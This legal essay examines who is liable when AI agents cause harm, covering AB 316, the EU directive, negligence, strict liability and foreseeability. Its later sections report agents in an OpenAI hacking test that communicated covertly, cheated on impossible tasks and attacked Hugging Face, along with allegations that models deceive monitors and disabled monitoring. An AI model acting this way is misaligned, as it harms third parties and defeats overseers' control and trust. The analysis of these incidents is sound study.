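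*Request for Signature* (2025), a letter from the Children's Advocacy Institute asking California's governor to sign a bill it co-sponsored, gives a modern version of this view. An AI system has no bank account or liability insurance, so victims who can blame only the machine get nothing. Developers who never have to pay also have less reason to be careful. Both points are sound, but they support different rules, because preventing carelessness is a reason to make careless developers pay, while compensating victims is a reason to make careful ones pay too.

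The people who profit from a system may also not be the ones who can make it safer. A developer that gives its model away earns nothing from it, even if it could have trained the model better, and a user who ends up with the stolen money can't retrain the model. The principle therefore needs rules about who pays and when, and legislators have begun to write them.

### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. When someone sues over harm allegedly caused by an AI system, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system may not argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The definition of AI is broad enough to cover everything from search engines to the most advanced models. The rule covers civil claims, so prosecutors can't rely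 on it.

Hardly anyone had used the defence that the statute bars. The California Senate Judiciary Committee found no example of a defendant succeeding with it, and cited *Moffatt* as a failed attempt. The California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it a theoretical defence that would probably fail. Supporters wanted to rule it out before companies could spend years litigating it. The Children's Advocacy Institute also pointed to a company already making a similar argument outside court. When a researcher complained that a chatbot had urged a user to commit suicide, its maker, Glimpse AI, declined to moderate such talk because that would be "censorship" of the AI's "language and thoughts".

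Industry groups thought the bill would do more than its supporters said. TechNet, which represents technology companies, told the Assembly committee that it would remove arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error, and so risk imposing strict liability. The committee replied that claimants would have to prove the same things as before. In June 2025, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce wrote to the Senate committee. They understood why legislators wanted to stop companies from blaming the machine, but feared that courts might exclude all evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The Senate committee answered that defendants could still present relevant evidence to rebut a claim.

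The version that became law has a new subdivision, absent from the bill that both committees analysed, that closely follows the wording of the joint objection. Under it, defendants may still present "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence about the "comparative fault of any other person or entity". According to the Children's Advocacy Institute, amendments in the Senate removed the opposition to the bill.

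In case B, then, the developer cannot argue that the agent made its own decision, though it can still argue that thorough testing gave no hint of such behaviour or that the user had switched off a safeguard. Account holders who sue for negligence must still prove that somebody was careless, so they will probably lose if everybody took care. AB 316 removes a defence but gives victims no new right to payment, so it is much more modest than the idea that whoever profits should pay.

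A careful lawyer might avoid the word "autonomous" and argue instead that the break-in was a superseding cause. American courts often decide such arguments by asking whether the later act was foreseeable, and the statute expressly allows evidence of foreseeability. But the statute protects only "other" defences, and calling the agent's act a superseding cause means that the agent caused the harm in place of the defendant, which sounds much like the barred defence.

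The bill's history doesn't settle the question. The Assembly committee quoted another committee, which predicted that defendants would argue that an AI system had acted unforeseeably, "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". That prediction was about an earlier version of the bill, and legislators later added words that protect evidence of foreseeability.

The most workable reading of AB 316 probably separates whether the AI system acted independently from whether the harm was foreseeable. A developer could still show that nobody had reason to expect harm of this kind, as a lawnmower maker could, but it could not escape liability for harm it should have expected by arguing that an AI system chose to cause it. On this reading, the statute rules out a civil defence based on Hart and Honoré's test when the later actor is an AI system, but leaves the foreseeability test in place. At least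 one lawsuit already relies on the statute, so a court may soon have to decide how to read it.

The statute also leaves human interveners alone. In case A, the developer can still point out that the user ordered the theft.

### The European Union's revised directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes clear that software is a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

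A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court would ask whether people are entitled to expect that an agent will not break into bank accounts when its user asks for money, and it's hard to imagine a court saying no. The court would not have to decide whether the agent made a choice.

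Under the old directive, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after it put the product on the market. This would be a generous defence for software that changes every week. The revised directive keeps manufacturers liable for later defects that come from software under their control, including updates and missing safety updates. Courts must also consider a product's ability to go on learning. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Matthias, by contrast, thought that a machine's continued learning made it unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible.

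The directive also covers damage caused by a defect together with a third party's act. The manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the third party. The preamble gives the example of a hacker who exploits a security flaw. The hacker acts freely, deliberately and with full information, but the manufacturer is still liable if the product was defective. In case A, the developer's liability would depend on whether an agent that obeys an order to rob people is defective.

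The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, even if the data is also used privately. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so account holders who lost only money would probably have to rely on other national law. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove this defence. A developer could therefore still escape liability for an agent's surprising act, but only by proving that nobody knew enough to discover the defect, which is much harder than proving that the developer took reasonable care.

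### Employees, animals and "risky agents"

Vicarious liability is a much older way of making one person liable for another's free choice. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), a solicitors' clerk tricked a widow into signing her property over to him. The House of Lords held the firm liable, although it had not known about the fraud or gained anything from it. The clerk acted freely and deliberately, but the firm was liable because he was doing the job it had given him.

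Some scholars would treat AI agents in the same way, so that a user or developer is liable whenever an agent does something that would be a civil wrong if a person did it. This gives a plausible result in case B, where the agent broke in while doing the job the user had given it. It works less well when an agent acts outside its task. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who sends an agent to buy party supplies online. The agent gets into an unrelated conversation with a stranger and defrauds them. An employer would not normally be liable for such a fraud, because it falls outside the employee's job. The Assembly committee wondered whether owners of rogue AI systems would make the same argument. If they did, courts would still have to decide whether an agent's independent act relieved the people behind it of liability, but they would do so by asking whether the act fell within the agent's task.

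Ramakrishnan also objects that vicarious liability focuses on the wrong party's conduct. Suppose a user asks an AI model whether a mushroom is edible, and the model wrongly says yes. If the model made the answer up, a court might call the model negligent. If it looked the answer up in a bad database that its developer had supplied, it may have acted reasonably. It would be absurd for the developer to escape liability because the model relied on the developer's own database.

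It is also unclear what a reasonable AI system would be. One could compare a medical system's error rate with that of competent doctors, but if most of those doctors use the same system, it will meet the standard automatically. Deliberate wrongs are easier to identify because they don't require comparing error rates. An agent that breaks into accounts, for example, has done something that would be a crime if a person did it.

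The law on animals avoids these difficulties because nobody has to decide whether the animal was at fault. Under the traditional common-law rule, the keeper of a tiger pays for any injury it causes, even if the cage was strong. A dog's owner pays without proof of carelessness only if he knew the dog was dangerous, although California and many other American states have since made owners pay for bites even if they did not know.

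The traditional rule for dogs fits some users fairly well. A user who knows that the agent broke into accounts last month is like the owner of a dog that has already bitten someone. But under this rule, a user with no such warning would not have to pay for the agent's first robbery. The comparison works differently for developers because they release many copies of the same agent, and a developer that hears of a break-in by one copy has been warned about the rest.

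Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin focus more on the people behind the system. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they argue that AI systems act for people but lack intentions of their own. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, so a company could escape such a rule by giving a job to software. Ayres and Balkin would prevent this with objective standards. Courts could ask whether the people who designed and used the system took reasonable care to reduce its risks, or could treat the system as if it had intended the foreseeable results of its actions.

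This would stop a bank from gaining a defence by replacing its loan officer with an AI agent, since the bank would owe its customers no less care than before. Ramakrishnan thinks Ayres and Balkin are wrong about intentions, because an agent that chooses means to reach its goals has intentions in the sense the law requires. The disagreement may not matter much in practice, because all three would have courts examine the conduct of the people behind the system. Ramakrishnan also counts Ayres and Balkin among the few scholars who have defended negligence as a basis for AI liability.

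### Strict liability and the careful developer

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would make developers pay for harm even when they had been careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Anyone who does either is strictly liable for the harm it causes, because the law treats both activities as "abnormally dangerous", meaning that they are uncommon and can put others at great risk even when done carefully.

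Weil thinks negligence law will let too many developers escape liability. A court normally looks for a precaution the defendant should have taken, but there may be none if an AI system's harmful behaviour emerges in a way nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent. Even when the developer was careless, the victim must show that the carelessness caused the harm. If the developer skipped a round of safety tests, for example, the account holders would have to show that those tests would have prevented the break-in. This may be very hard when nobody can trace why the model behaved as it did.

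Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous system can itself be careless, even if nobody knows how to make it safer. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman in the road. Lord Reid said that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. A developer who told a jury that nothing could have stopped its agent from robbing people would invite punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no developer that had tried this argument in a case about its model's dangerous behaviour. American courts often accept weaker proof of causation once a claimant has clearly shown carelessness.

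These are good replies where the risk was large. But the woman in *Bolton v Stone* lost, because the chance of a ball hitting anyone was so small that a reasonable club could ignore it. The careful developer in case B is in the club's position. If the developer tested its agent thoroughly, and the remaining risk was small and worth taking, the account holders would win under a strict liability rule and lose under a negligence rule.

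Ramakrishnan accepts this result mainly because developers don't receive all the benefits of what they make. An AI model might teach programming so well that a complete beginner learns enough to hack into a cryptocurrency wallet. Its other users may do a great deal of good with what they learn, but the developer earns only a fraction of what that is worth. If the developer had to pay for every theft, it might make the model a worse teacher. Similarly, a developer that had to pay whenever someone misused facts about safe doses of a medicine would train its model to give as little information as possible.

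Weil answers that governments should subsidise AI development that benefits other people. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work, because a developer with a generous grant would still save money by training its model not to answer the question about doses. Only a subsidy for giving useful answers in particular situations would change that, and it would be very difficult to run.

This argument is persuasive about teaching and medical advice, where the same answer helps one person and harms another. It is much weaker in case B, because society gains nothing from agents that rob strangers. Strict liability might make developers too cautious about letting agents handle money, but that is a smaller drawback. Ramakrishnan accepts that a strict rule limited to egregious behaviour by AI systems would largely avoid the problem.

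Weil's proposal also faces a legal obstacle. American courts have generally imposed this kind of strict liability on people who use dangerous things, not on those who sell them. Under a leading summary of American tort law, an activity in common use can't count as abnormally dangerous, so the more widespread powerful AI becomes, the harder it will be to hold its developers strictly liable on this ground. Legislators could change these rules, but judges might be reluctant to.

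### When a malfunction is evidence of carelessness

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the basis of liability but make it easier to prove. Normally a claimant must produce evidence that the defendant was careless, or the judge will end the case before the jury decides it. Under the proposed "behavioral malfunction doctrine", an AI system's behaviour could be enough evidence. If the system did something closely resembling an intentional civil wrong or a crime, or clearly violated people's expectations of safety, the jury could find the developer negligent without expert evidence about how the developer trained or tested it.

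The idea comes from the old rule of *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that happened. The developer could still persuade the jury that it had been careful. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had been careful. The revised European directive similarly requires courts to presume that a product was defective if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

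Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, which uses the malfunction doctrine, the break-in's resemblance to a person's deliberate crime helps the account holders get their case to a jury. On the view that an AI system can be an intervening agent, a closer resemblance strengthens the developer's defence instead.

This makes sense if careful developers rarely release agents that commit crimes. But one crime may be weak evidence of carelessness if the agent has completed a hundred million tasks without committing another. Even the best possible agent might occasionally do something terrible. A jury would need to know how often this happens, and the developer is likely to have the figures. That is a reason to prefer the stronger version, in which a developer that wants to rely on its safety record has to produce it.

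The malfunction doctrine would not be enough in case B, because American negligence law imposes no general duty to avoid causing other people purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with a stock trader who also trains parrots. One parrot escapes and says clever-sounding things about the market, and a stranger who follows its advice loses money. The trader owes the stranger nothing, however foreseeable the loss was. The developer of an AI agent that defrauds people is in much the same position, so the account holders might prove that the developer was careless and still recover nothing.

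Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black hole" and proposes a new duty to fill it. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to release agents whose acts would be crimes or intentional civil wrongs if a person committed them. *Moore Charitable Foundation v PJT Partners* (2023) gives this some support. In that case, New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue the investment bank that employed the fraudster, because the bank allegedly knew or should have known that he was likely to commit fraud. A developer's connection with its agent is closer, since it made the agent rather than just hiring it.

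Both reforms would require judges to change the law, whereas AB 316 is already in force. But AB 316 only stops a defendant from making one bad argument. It does not give the account holders in case B what they need, which is a duty that covers their loss and a practical way to prove that the developer broke it.

### Care, use and bankruptcy

In the standard economic comparison, negligence and strict liability can both encourage a company to take sensible precautions, but only strict liability also makes it consider how much of a risky activity to do. A lorry driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier exposes more pedestrians to danger. Few courts would call this negligent if he drove well, but if he had to pay for every accident, he would take the longer route only when he thought the view was worth the added risk.

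A company that releases a million well-tested agents will probably cause more harm than one that releases a thousand, even if each agent is equally safe. This favours strict liability for AI agents. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence court can also ask whether a company should have released a system at all. It can, but it would find it much harder to decide that the company should have run 600,000 copies instead of a million.

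Bankruptcy complicates the comparison, because a company can't lose more than it has. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer worth $5 billion whose system might cause a $200 billion disaster. The developer can choose between three safety programmes, and without any of them the risk of disaster is 2%. The last two columns below follow from Ramakrishnan's figures.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's expected loss if always liable | Expected harm to victims |
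|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $200 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society. But under strict liability, a developer that cares only about money will choose the basic one. Including the developer's expected loss, the basic programme costs it $60 million, the advanced one $75 million and the comprehensive one $205 million. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence does better, because a developer that takes reasonable care can hope to escape liability and survive. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable, the developer can spend $50 million on it and owe nothing, so it has a reason to choose that programme over the basic one.

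A negligence rule doesn't solve the whole problem, however. If the court would accept only the comprehensive programme, the developer will still choose not to buy it and risk bankruptcy, because even with the basic programme its expected cost is only $60 million. In this example, no rule about when the developer must pay can make a $200 million programme worth buying for the developer.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) suggests requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer covering the full $200 billion would charge far less for a 0.1% risk than for a 1% risk, and the saving would easily pay for the comprehensive programme. It is doubtful whether any insurer would sell such a policy. Weil would also let courts award punitive damages more readily after smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes, when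 the developer can still pay them.

None of this matters much in an ordinary instance of case B, where a large developer could easily repay the account holders. Ramakrishnan's argument about bankruptcy is a reason to worry about using strict liability for catastrophes, but it doesn't settle whether developers should be strictly liable for thefts when they can afford to repay the victims.

### Reasons not to look

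Ramakrishnan warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating risks and telling anyone about them. If a developer investigates whether its agents steal and finds that they do, it can fix the problem, and its diligence may impress a jury. But the account holders' lawyers can also use its reports to show that the agent caused the loss and that the developer knew about the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have long had the same incentive not to investigate, but regulators can require them to test their products. With advanced AI, society depends heavily on developers to discover the dangers.

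Strict liability would not remove this incentive, because victims would still need evidence that a particular system had harmed them. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model for anyone to download. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can keep records of how people use the model. Once thousands of people have their own copies, a victim may never be able to prove which model a criminal used. Under either rule, the developer is safer from lawsuits if it chooses the more dangerous kind of release. Negligence at least gives the developer a reason to hesitate, because a jury might find that choice careless.

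Legislators could reduce the problem by making developers pay extra damages if they failed to look for a harm, failed to report it or never hired independent investigators. The revised European directive lets courts order manufacturers to disclose evidence, and presume that a product was defective if its manufacturer refuses. But courts can't order the disclosure of results from tests that nobody ran. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability needs support from regulation, with officials or independent experts who can check that developers are investigating risks before anyone gets hurt.

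Developers have an especially strong incentive not to look for risks where they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, as they can under AB 316. Ignorance is not a complete excuse, because a court will ask what the developer should have known. But a developer that never tests its agents for theft has no damaging report for the account holders' lawyers to find, and it can more easily tell a jury that nobody expected a break-in.

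## Whether the AI system's act was foreseeable

A court that refuses to treat an AI agent as a person has little reason to apply Hart and Honoré's test, but it can still ask whether the defendant should have expected the kind of act the AI carried out. Many negligence claims will depend on the answer. The careful user in case B is not liable because they had no reason to expect a theft. AB 316 stops a company from blaming its AI's autonomy but still lets it argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

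Some lawyers have suggested that AI systems that keep learning behave so unpredictably that their acts could count as superseding causes. Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, doubts that this will shield developers completely, and quotes the American judge Richard Posner on a zoo that lets a tiger escape. The zoo can't argue that the tiger was the superseding cause of the mauling, just as the decorator can't blame the thief under the foreseeability test. However, it is much less obvious what people should expect of an AI agent than what they should expect of a tiger.

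### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of barristers, other lawyers and academics led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on liability for harm from AI. According to LawtechUK, it covers harm that nobody caused deliberately, under English private law, so it is no guide to criminal cases. It doesn't bind any court. But courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, as Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, so judges may well pay attention to this one.

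The Taskforce starts from the premise that an AI system is not a legal person and so can't be liable for anything. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), this means nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, because vicarious liability requires another legal person who is liable first. An English claimant therefore can't treat the system as the defendant's employee, which makes foreseeability more important.

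The Taskforce compares an AI developer whose system is misused to a knife maker. As Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains, a knife maker presumably knows that some people will misuse its knives, but it is not generally liable for a stabbing because the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation. The Taskforce thinks developers and deployers are similarly unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses their AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for them to be liable.

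Stabbings are entirely foreseeable, so it is the criminal's own choice, not a lack of foreseeability, that protects the knife maker. For human misuse, the Taskforce therefore relies on something close to Hart and Honoré's test.

The Taskforce treats an AI system's own acts differently. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes it as saying that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm that the AI causes when acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Freshfields reports that such acts resemble human decisions, but that it is not always clear that the law could hold anyone responsible for them.

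In case A, where the user orders the break-in, the developer is in roughly the knife maker's position, but has more ways to prevent misuse. A developer can train an agent to refuse an order to rob people, and can often cut off a customer who keeps trying, so the exception for misuse that the developer could have prevented may cover a good many cases. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* also doubts the comparison, because people can do far more widespread damage with an AI model than with a knife, though it still expects successful claims against the makers of general-purpose models to be very rare.

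In cases B and C nobody has misused anything, so the Taskforce would ask whether the developer or deployer could have expected a break-in. Other parts of the Taskforce's statement weaken its phrase "highly likely". A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which other companies build their products. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce thinks the developer of such a model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for uses that were unforeseeable or that others hadn't tested enough. These models have so many uses that a claimant may struggle to show that any particular one was foreseeable. The Taskforce also accepts that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable for the most autonomous systems unless tort law develops.

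When everyone took care, the victim usually bears the loss, and the statement doesn't change that either. The Law Gazette reported that a speaker for the Taskforce acknowledged this gap and noted that strict liability under English consumer law does not apply to pure software. Hospitals and employers are an exception, because they owe some duties that they can't delegate. A hospital that uses another company's diagnostic tool could be liable for a fault in it even after taking every reasonable step to keep the patient safe.

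### How to describe what the agent did

Whether acts "of the kind in question" were foreseeable depends on what kind they were, and the two sides in a lawsuit will describe them differently. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects claimants to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to focus on the particular chain of events. In case B, both descriptions will be true. The developer will say that nobody could have predicted this break-in, at these banks, in response to a polite request for money. The account holders will say that an agent with a hard goal gained unauthorised access to a computer system, which is much easier to foresee.

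Either side can skew the question of foreseeability by describing the event so broadly that it is always foreseeable ("an AI agent did some harm"), or in so much detail, down to the account numbers, that it never is. The law usually requires only that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about.

According to Abungu, American courts apply this rule at different stages of a negligence case. In most states, the judge first considers foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. A jury then decides whether the defendant was careless, based on the risks the conduct created, regardless of what happened afterwards. Two friends who get equally drunk and drive home are equally negligent, even if one hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. Finally, on legal cause, the jury decides whether the injury was "of the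 same general nature as the foreseeable risk", as a Connecticut court put it.

Abungu notes that a claim can still fail at the last stage because the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that the exact manner of harm need not be foreseeable. But courts have held injuries foreseeable even when the chain of events was very unusual. In one case, a collision sent a railway engine careering around a circular track until it struck a passenger in a second crash. In another, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi.

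The description of a harm can also depend on who caused it. In *Watson v. Kentucky* (1910), as Kowert recounts, a railway company had carelessly spilled gasoline in a street. The resulting fire was foreseeable if a man had started it accidentally while lighting a cigar, but not if he had started it deliberately, in which case the company was not liable. Kowert says that courts have since moved away from treating every deliberate wrong as a superseding cause. If an AI agent had lit the gasoline in pursuit of some goal, the *Watson* court would have had to decide whether the agent was more like the careless smoker or the arsonist. Under the Taskforce's approach, a court would need to decide only whether the company should have expected agents to do such things.

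One sensible way to choose a description is to ask what a precaution would have needed to guard against. A developer that restricts an agent's internet access doesn't need to know which bank the agent would otherwise have robbed, or how. The restriction guards against many kinds of break-in, so "unauthorised access by an agent given a hard goal" is about the right level of detail. "Some harm" is too broad, because the only precaution against it is not to release the agent at all.

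The legal scholar Yavar Bathaee, whom Abungu cites, raises a more basic difficulty. It seems odd to expect a reasonable person to foresee a system's behaviour if the people who built it can't. But builders who can't predict a system's specific actions may still be able to predict what it will try to achieve. Nobody could say in advance which moves AlphaGo, Google's program for playing the board game Go, would make against a champion, but everybody knew that it would try to win. Similarly, an agent's developer may have good reason to expect that it will try to get around an obstacle, even if they can't predict how.

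Abungu reports that Weil and Herbosch both hold that a developer can be liable if the general risk or category of harm was foreseeable, even if the specific harm was not. In cases of personal injury, Abungu would go further and have judges treat it as foreseeable, as a matter of law, that autonomous agents may injure people through malfunction, misuse or goals that conflict with human intentions. Juries would still decide whether the developer had been careless and whether the injury was too remote. Abungu argues that developers choose to build systems they can't fully understand or predict, because these perform better, so it would be unfair to let them use that unpredictability as a defence.

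This is persuasive where a more predictable design was available, but often there may not have been one. Abungu says research into the inner workings of neural networks has a long way to go, which suggests that for many agents the only real choice was whether to build them. That choice is harder to call careless if the agent does a great deal of good. Abungu's proposal also wouldn't help the account holders in case B, who lost money but weren't hurt.

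### One run in 100,000

A rare failure is easier to foresee when a system is run many times. Suppose a developer releases an agent with a fault that makes it break into somebody's account once in every 100,000 runs, and customers run it a million times in the first year. The expected number of break-ins is ten. If the runs are independent, the chance of a year without any break-ins is about 1 in 22,000. The developer can therefore be almost certain that at least one will happen, even though it can't know which customer's agent will be responsible.

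A customer who runs the agent 200 times in the year faces only about a 1 in 500 chance that one of those runs will lead to a break-in. The same break-in can therefore be foreseeable to the developer but, for practical purposes, unforeseeable to the user whose request set it off. The developer's lawyer may correctly say that the agent behaves properly 99.999% of the time, but the developer released it for a million runs, and at that rate about ten of them would lead to break-ins.

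All this assumes that the developer knows the failure rate. If it runs 10,000 tests before release, it has about a 90% chance of seeing no break-in. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that after *n* trials without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests without a break-in, that limit is 3 in 10,000, which would still allow up to 300 break-ins in a million runs. The developer would therefore have evidence that break-ins are rare, but not that they are unforeseeable.

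A company can foresee a failure and still not be careless. Kowert sets out the American judge Learned Hand's formula, under which omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of the harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the harm (*L*), or *B* < *PL*. If each of the ten break-ins costs the victims $60,000, the expected loss is $600,000. A developer is then negligent if it omits a safeguard that would prevent them all for $200,000, but not if the safeguard would cost $5 million. Matthias thought that performance statistics couldn't settle who was responsible for a particular mistake. He may be right about blame, but a negligence court needs those statistics to judge whether the release was careful.

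The figure of 1 in 22,000 depends on the runs being independent, and copies of the same agent may not be, because they share the same weaknesses and may influence each other. Break-ins could still average ten a year, but all ten might happen on the same afternoon.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of agents acted together during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, describes what happened. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on a message board that nobody had authorised, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that the test's design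 had accidentally made impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

METR found that the agents' attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test scored them, not at stealing the answers. Their recorded reasoning also showed that they recognised it as outside their assigned tasks.

METR acknowledges limits to these findings. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from their data. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where the report notes otherwise. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue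 AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

The breach is a version of case B in which OpenAI was developer, deployer and user at once. It set the goal, and the agents chose the means. One important difference is that OpenAI had asked its agents to hack in a test, though not to hack Hugging Face, so it had more reason to expect a break-in than a user who asks for money.

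Described narrowly, the attack was probably unforeseeable. Few people would have predicted that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents would organise themselves and attack an outside company for clues about a test. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators recalls seeing reports that agents had been leaving notes for each other, and thinking these might be a garbled account of something more ordinary. If a specialist was surprised even after the news broke, OpenAI can fairly say it didn't foresee the attack.

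The act is much less surprising when described more broadly: an agent built to hack, facing a task it couldn't complete honestly, broke into a computer system outside the test. OpenAI had put the agents in an isolated environment, and one obvious reason to isolate a hacking agent is that it might otherwise hack something real. The isolation is also evidence of care, so it doesn't show that OpenAI was negligent, but it makes it hard to argue that nobody had thought of the risk.

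The scale of the attack may not help OpenAI much either. If the kind of harm was foreseeable, it usually doesn't matter that the harm was greater than anyone expected, or that the agents caused it in an elaborate way.

METR did not investigate what OpenAI should have expected. It mentions earlier incidents from training, which OpenAI had described in a public presentation, but these were outside the scope of its inquiry. A court could give more weight to what happened in those incidents, and to who at OpenAI knew about them by early July, than to anything on the message board.

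### The two lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST alleges OpenAI switched off its agents' cybersecurity guardrails and set them tasks that they couldn't solve as intended. METR's findings support the allegation about impossible tasks, but not any suggestion that OpenAI set them on purpose. LASST says that responding to the breach diverted its work and resources. It wants an injunction, a court order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission or causing others to do so.

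LASST sued under California's unfair competition law and alleges violations of the state's computer access and fraud law. It claims that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". That is a more serious accusation than carelessness, and LASST could not prove it just by showing that OpenAI should have foreseen a breach.

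The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act raises a similar problem. It requires intent, and no court has decided how to establish intent when an AI program causes the intrusion, according to law firms cited in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. On 5 August a US appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in a claim under the Act against Perplexity, an AI company whose agents had covertly accessed customers' Amazon accounts. But those agents were working for human users, whereas nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

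California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. He calls this a public nuisance, broadly an unreasonable interference with rights everyone shares. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

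*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI has developed models that ignore instructions, cheat on tasks and try to deceive the people monitoring them. If OpenAI knew this before July, that is strong evidence that it should have expected something like the breach.

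Some of the evidence in the complaint came too late to show that the act was foreseeable. Bonta points to OpenAI's announcement in October that agents working inside the company had disabled monitoring. Courts judge a defendant by what it knew or should have known at the time. The October announcement is weak evidence of what OpenAI should have expected in July, unless the events it described happened before then. It is much better evidence of what the company should expect now, which is relevant to a suit that seeks changes in its future conduct.

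OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said that since the breach, OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions or goals. Pusateri said the company would also keep working with the attorney general's office.

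The remark about other labs may hurt OpenAI as much as it helps. If OpenAI took the same precautions as its competitors, a jury might decide that it was reasonably careful. But if every major lab had already identified the problem, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

Neither lawsuit appears to have produced a ruling yet, so all of these remain allegations. *AI liability enters the real world*, by the English law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, discusses the breach alongside the Taskforce's statement and predicts that courts will not be persuaded by the argument that "the AI did it". AB 316 should prevent OpenAI from making that argument in California. However, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open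 legal question.

### After the first incident

Whatever OpenAI should have expected in July, the next breach of this kind will be less surprising. The Independent Tribune says that if agents hack more often, it could become easier to argue that such breaches were foreseeable. Agents may already be hacking more often. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible examples of problematic behaviour by agents.

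An incident at one company also makes similar acts more foreseeable to other companies. Courts ask what a reasonable developer would have known, and a reasonable developer would know about a famous failure at a competitor. The public METR report describes in detail how agents respond to tasks they can't complete. A company that now gives hacking agents a hard test and a way to reach the outside world can't easily argue that it didn't know the risk.

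A developer might answer that its model is different, or that it has fixed the fault. This could be a good answer if the developer has tested the model under similar conditions, but it is weak without such tests because the breach involved several different models.
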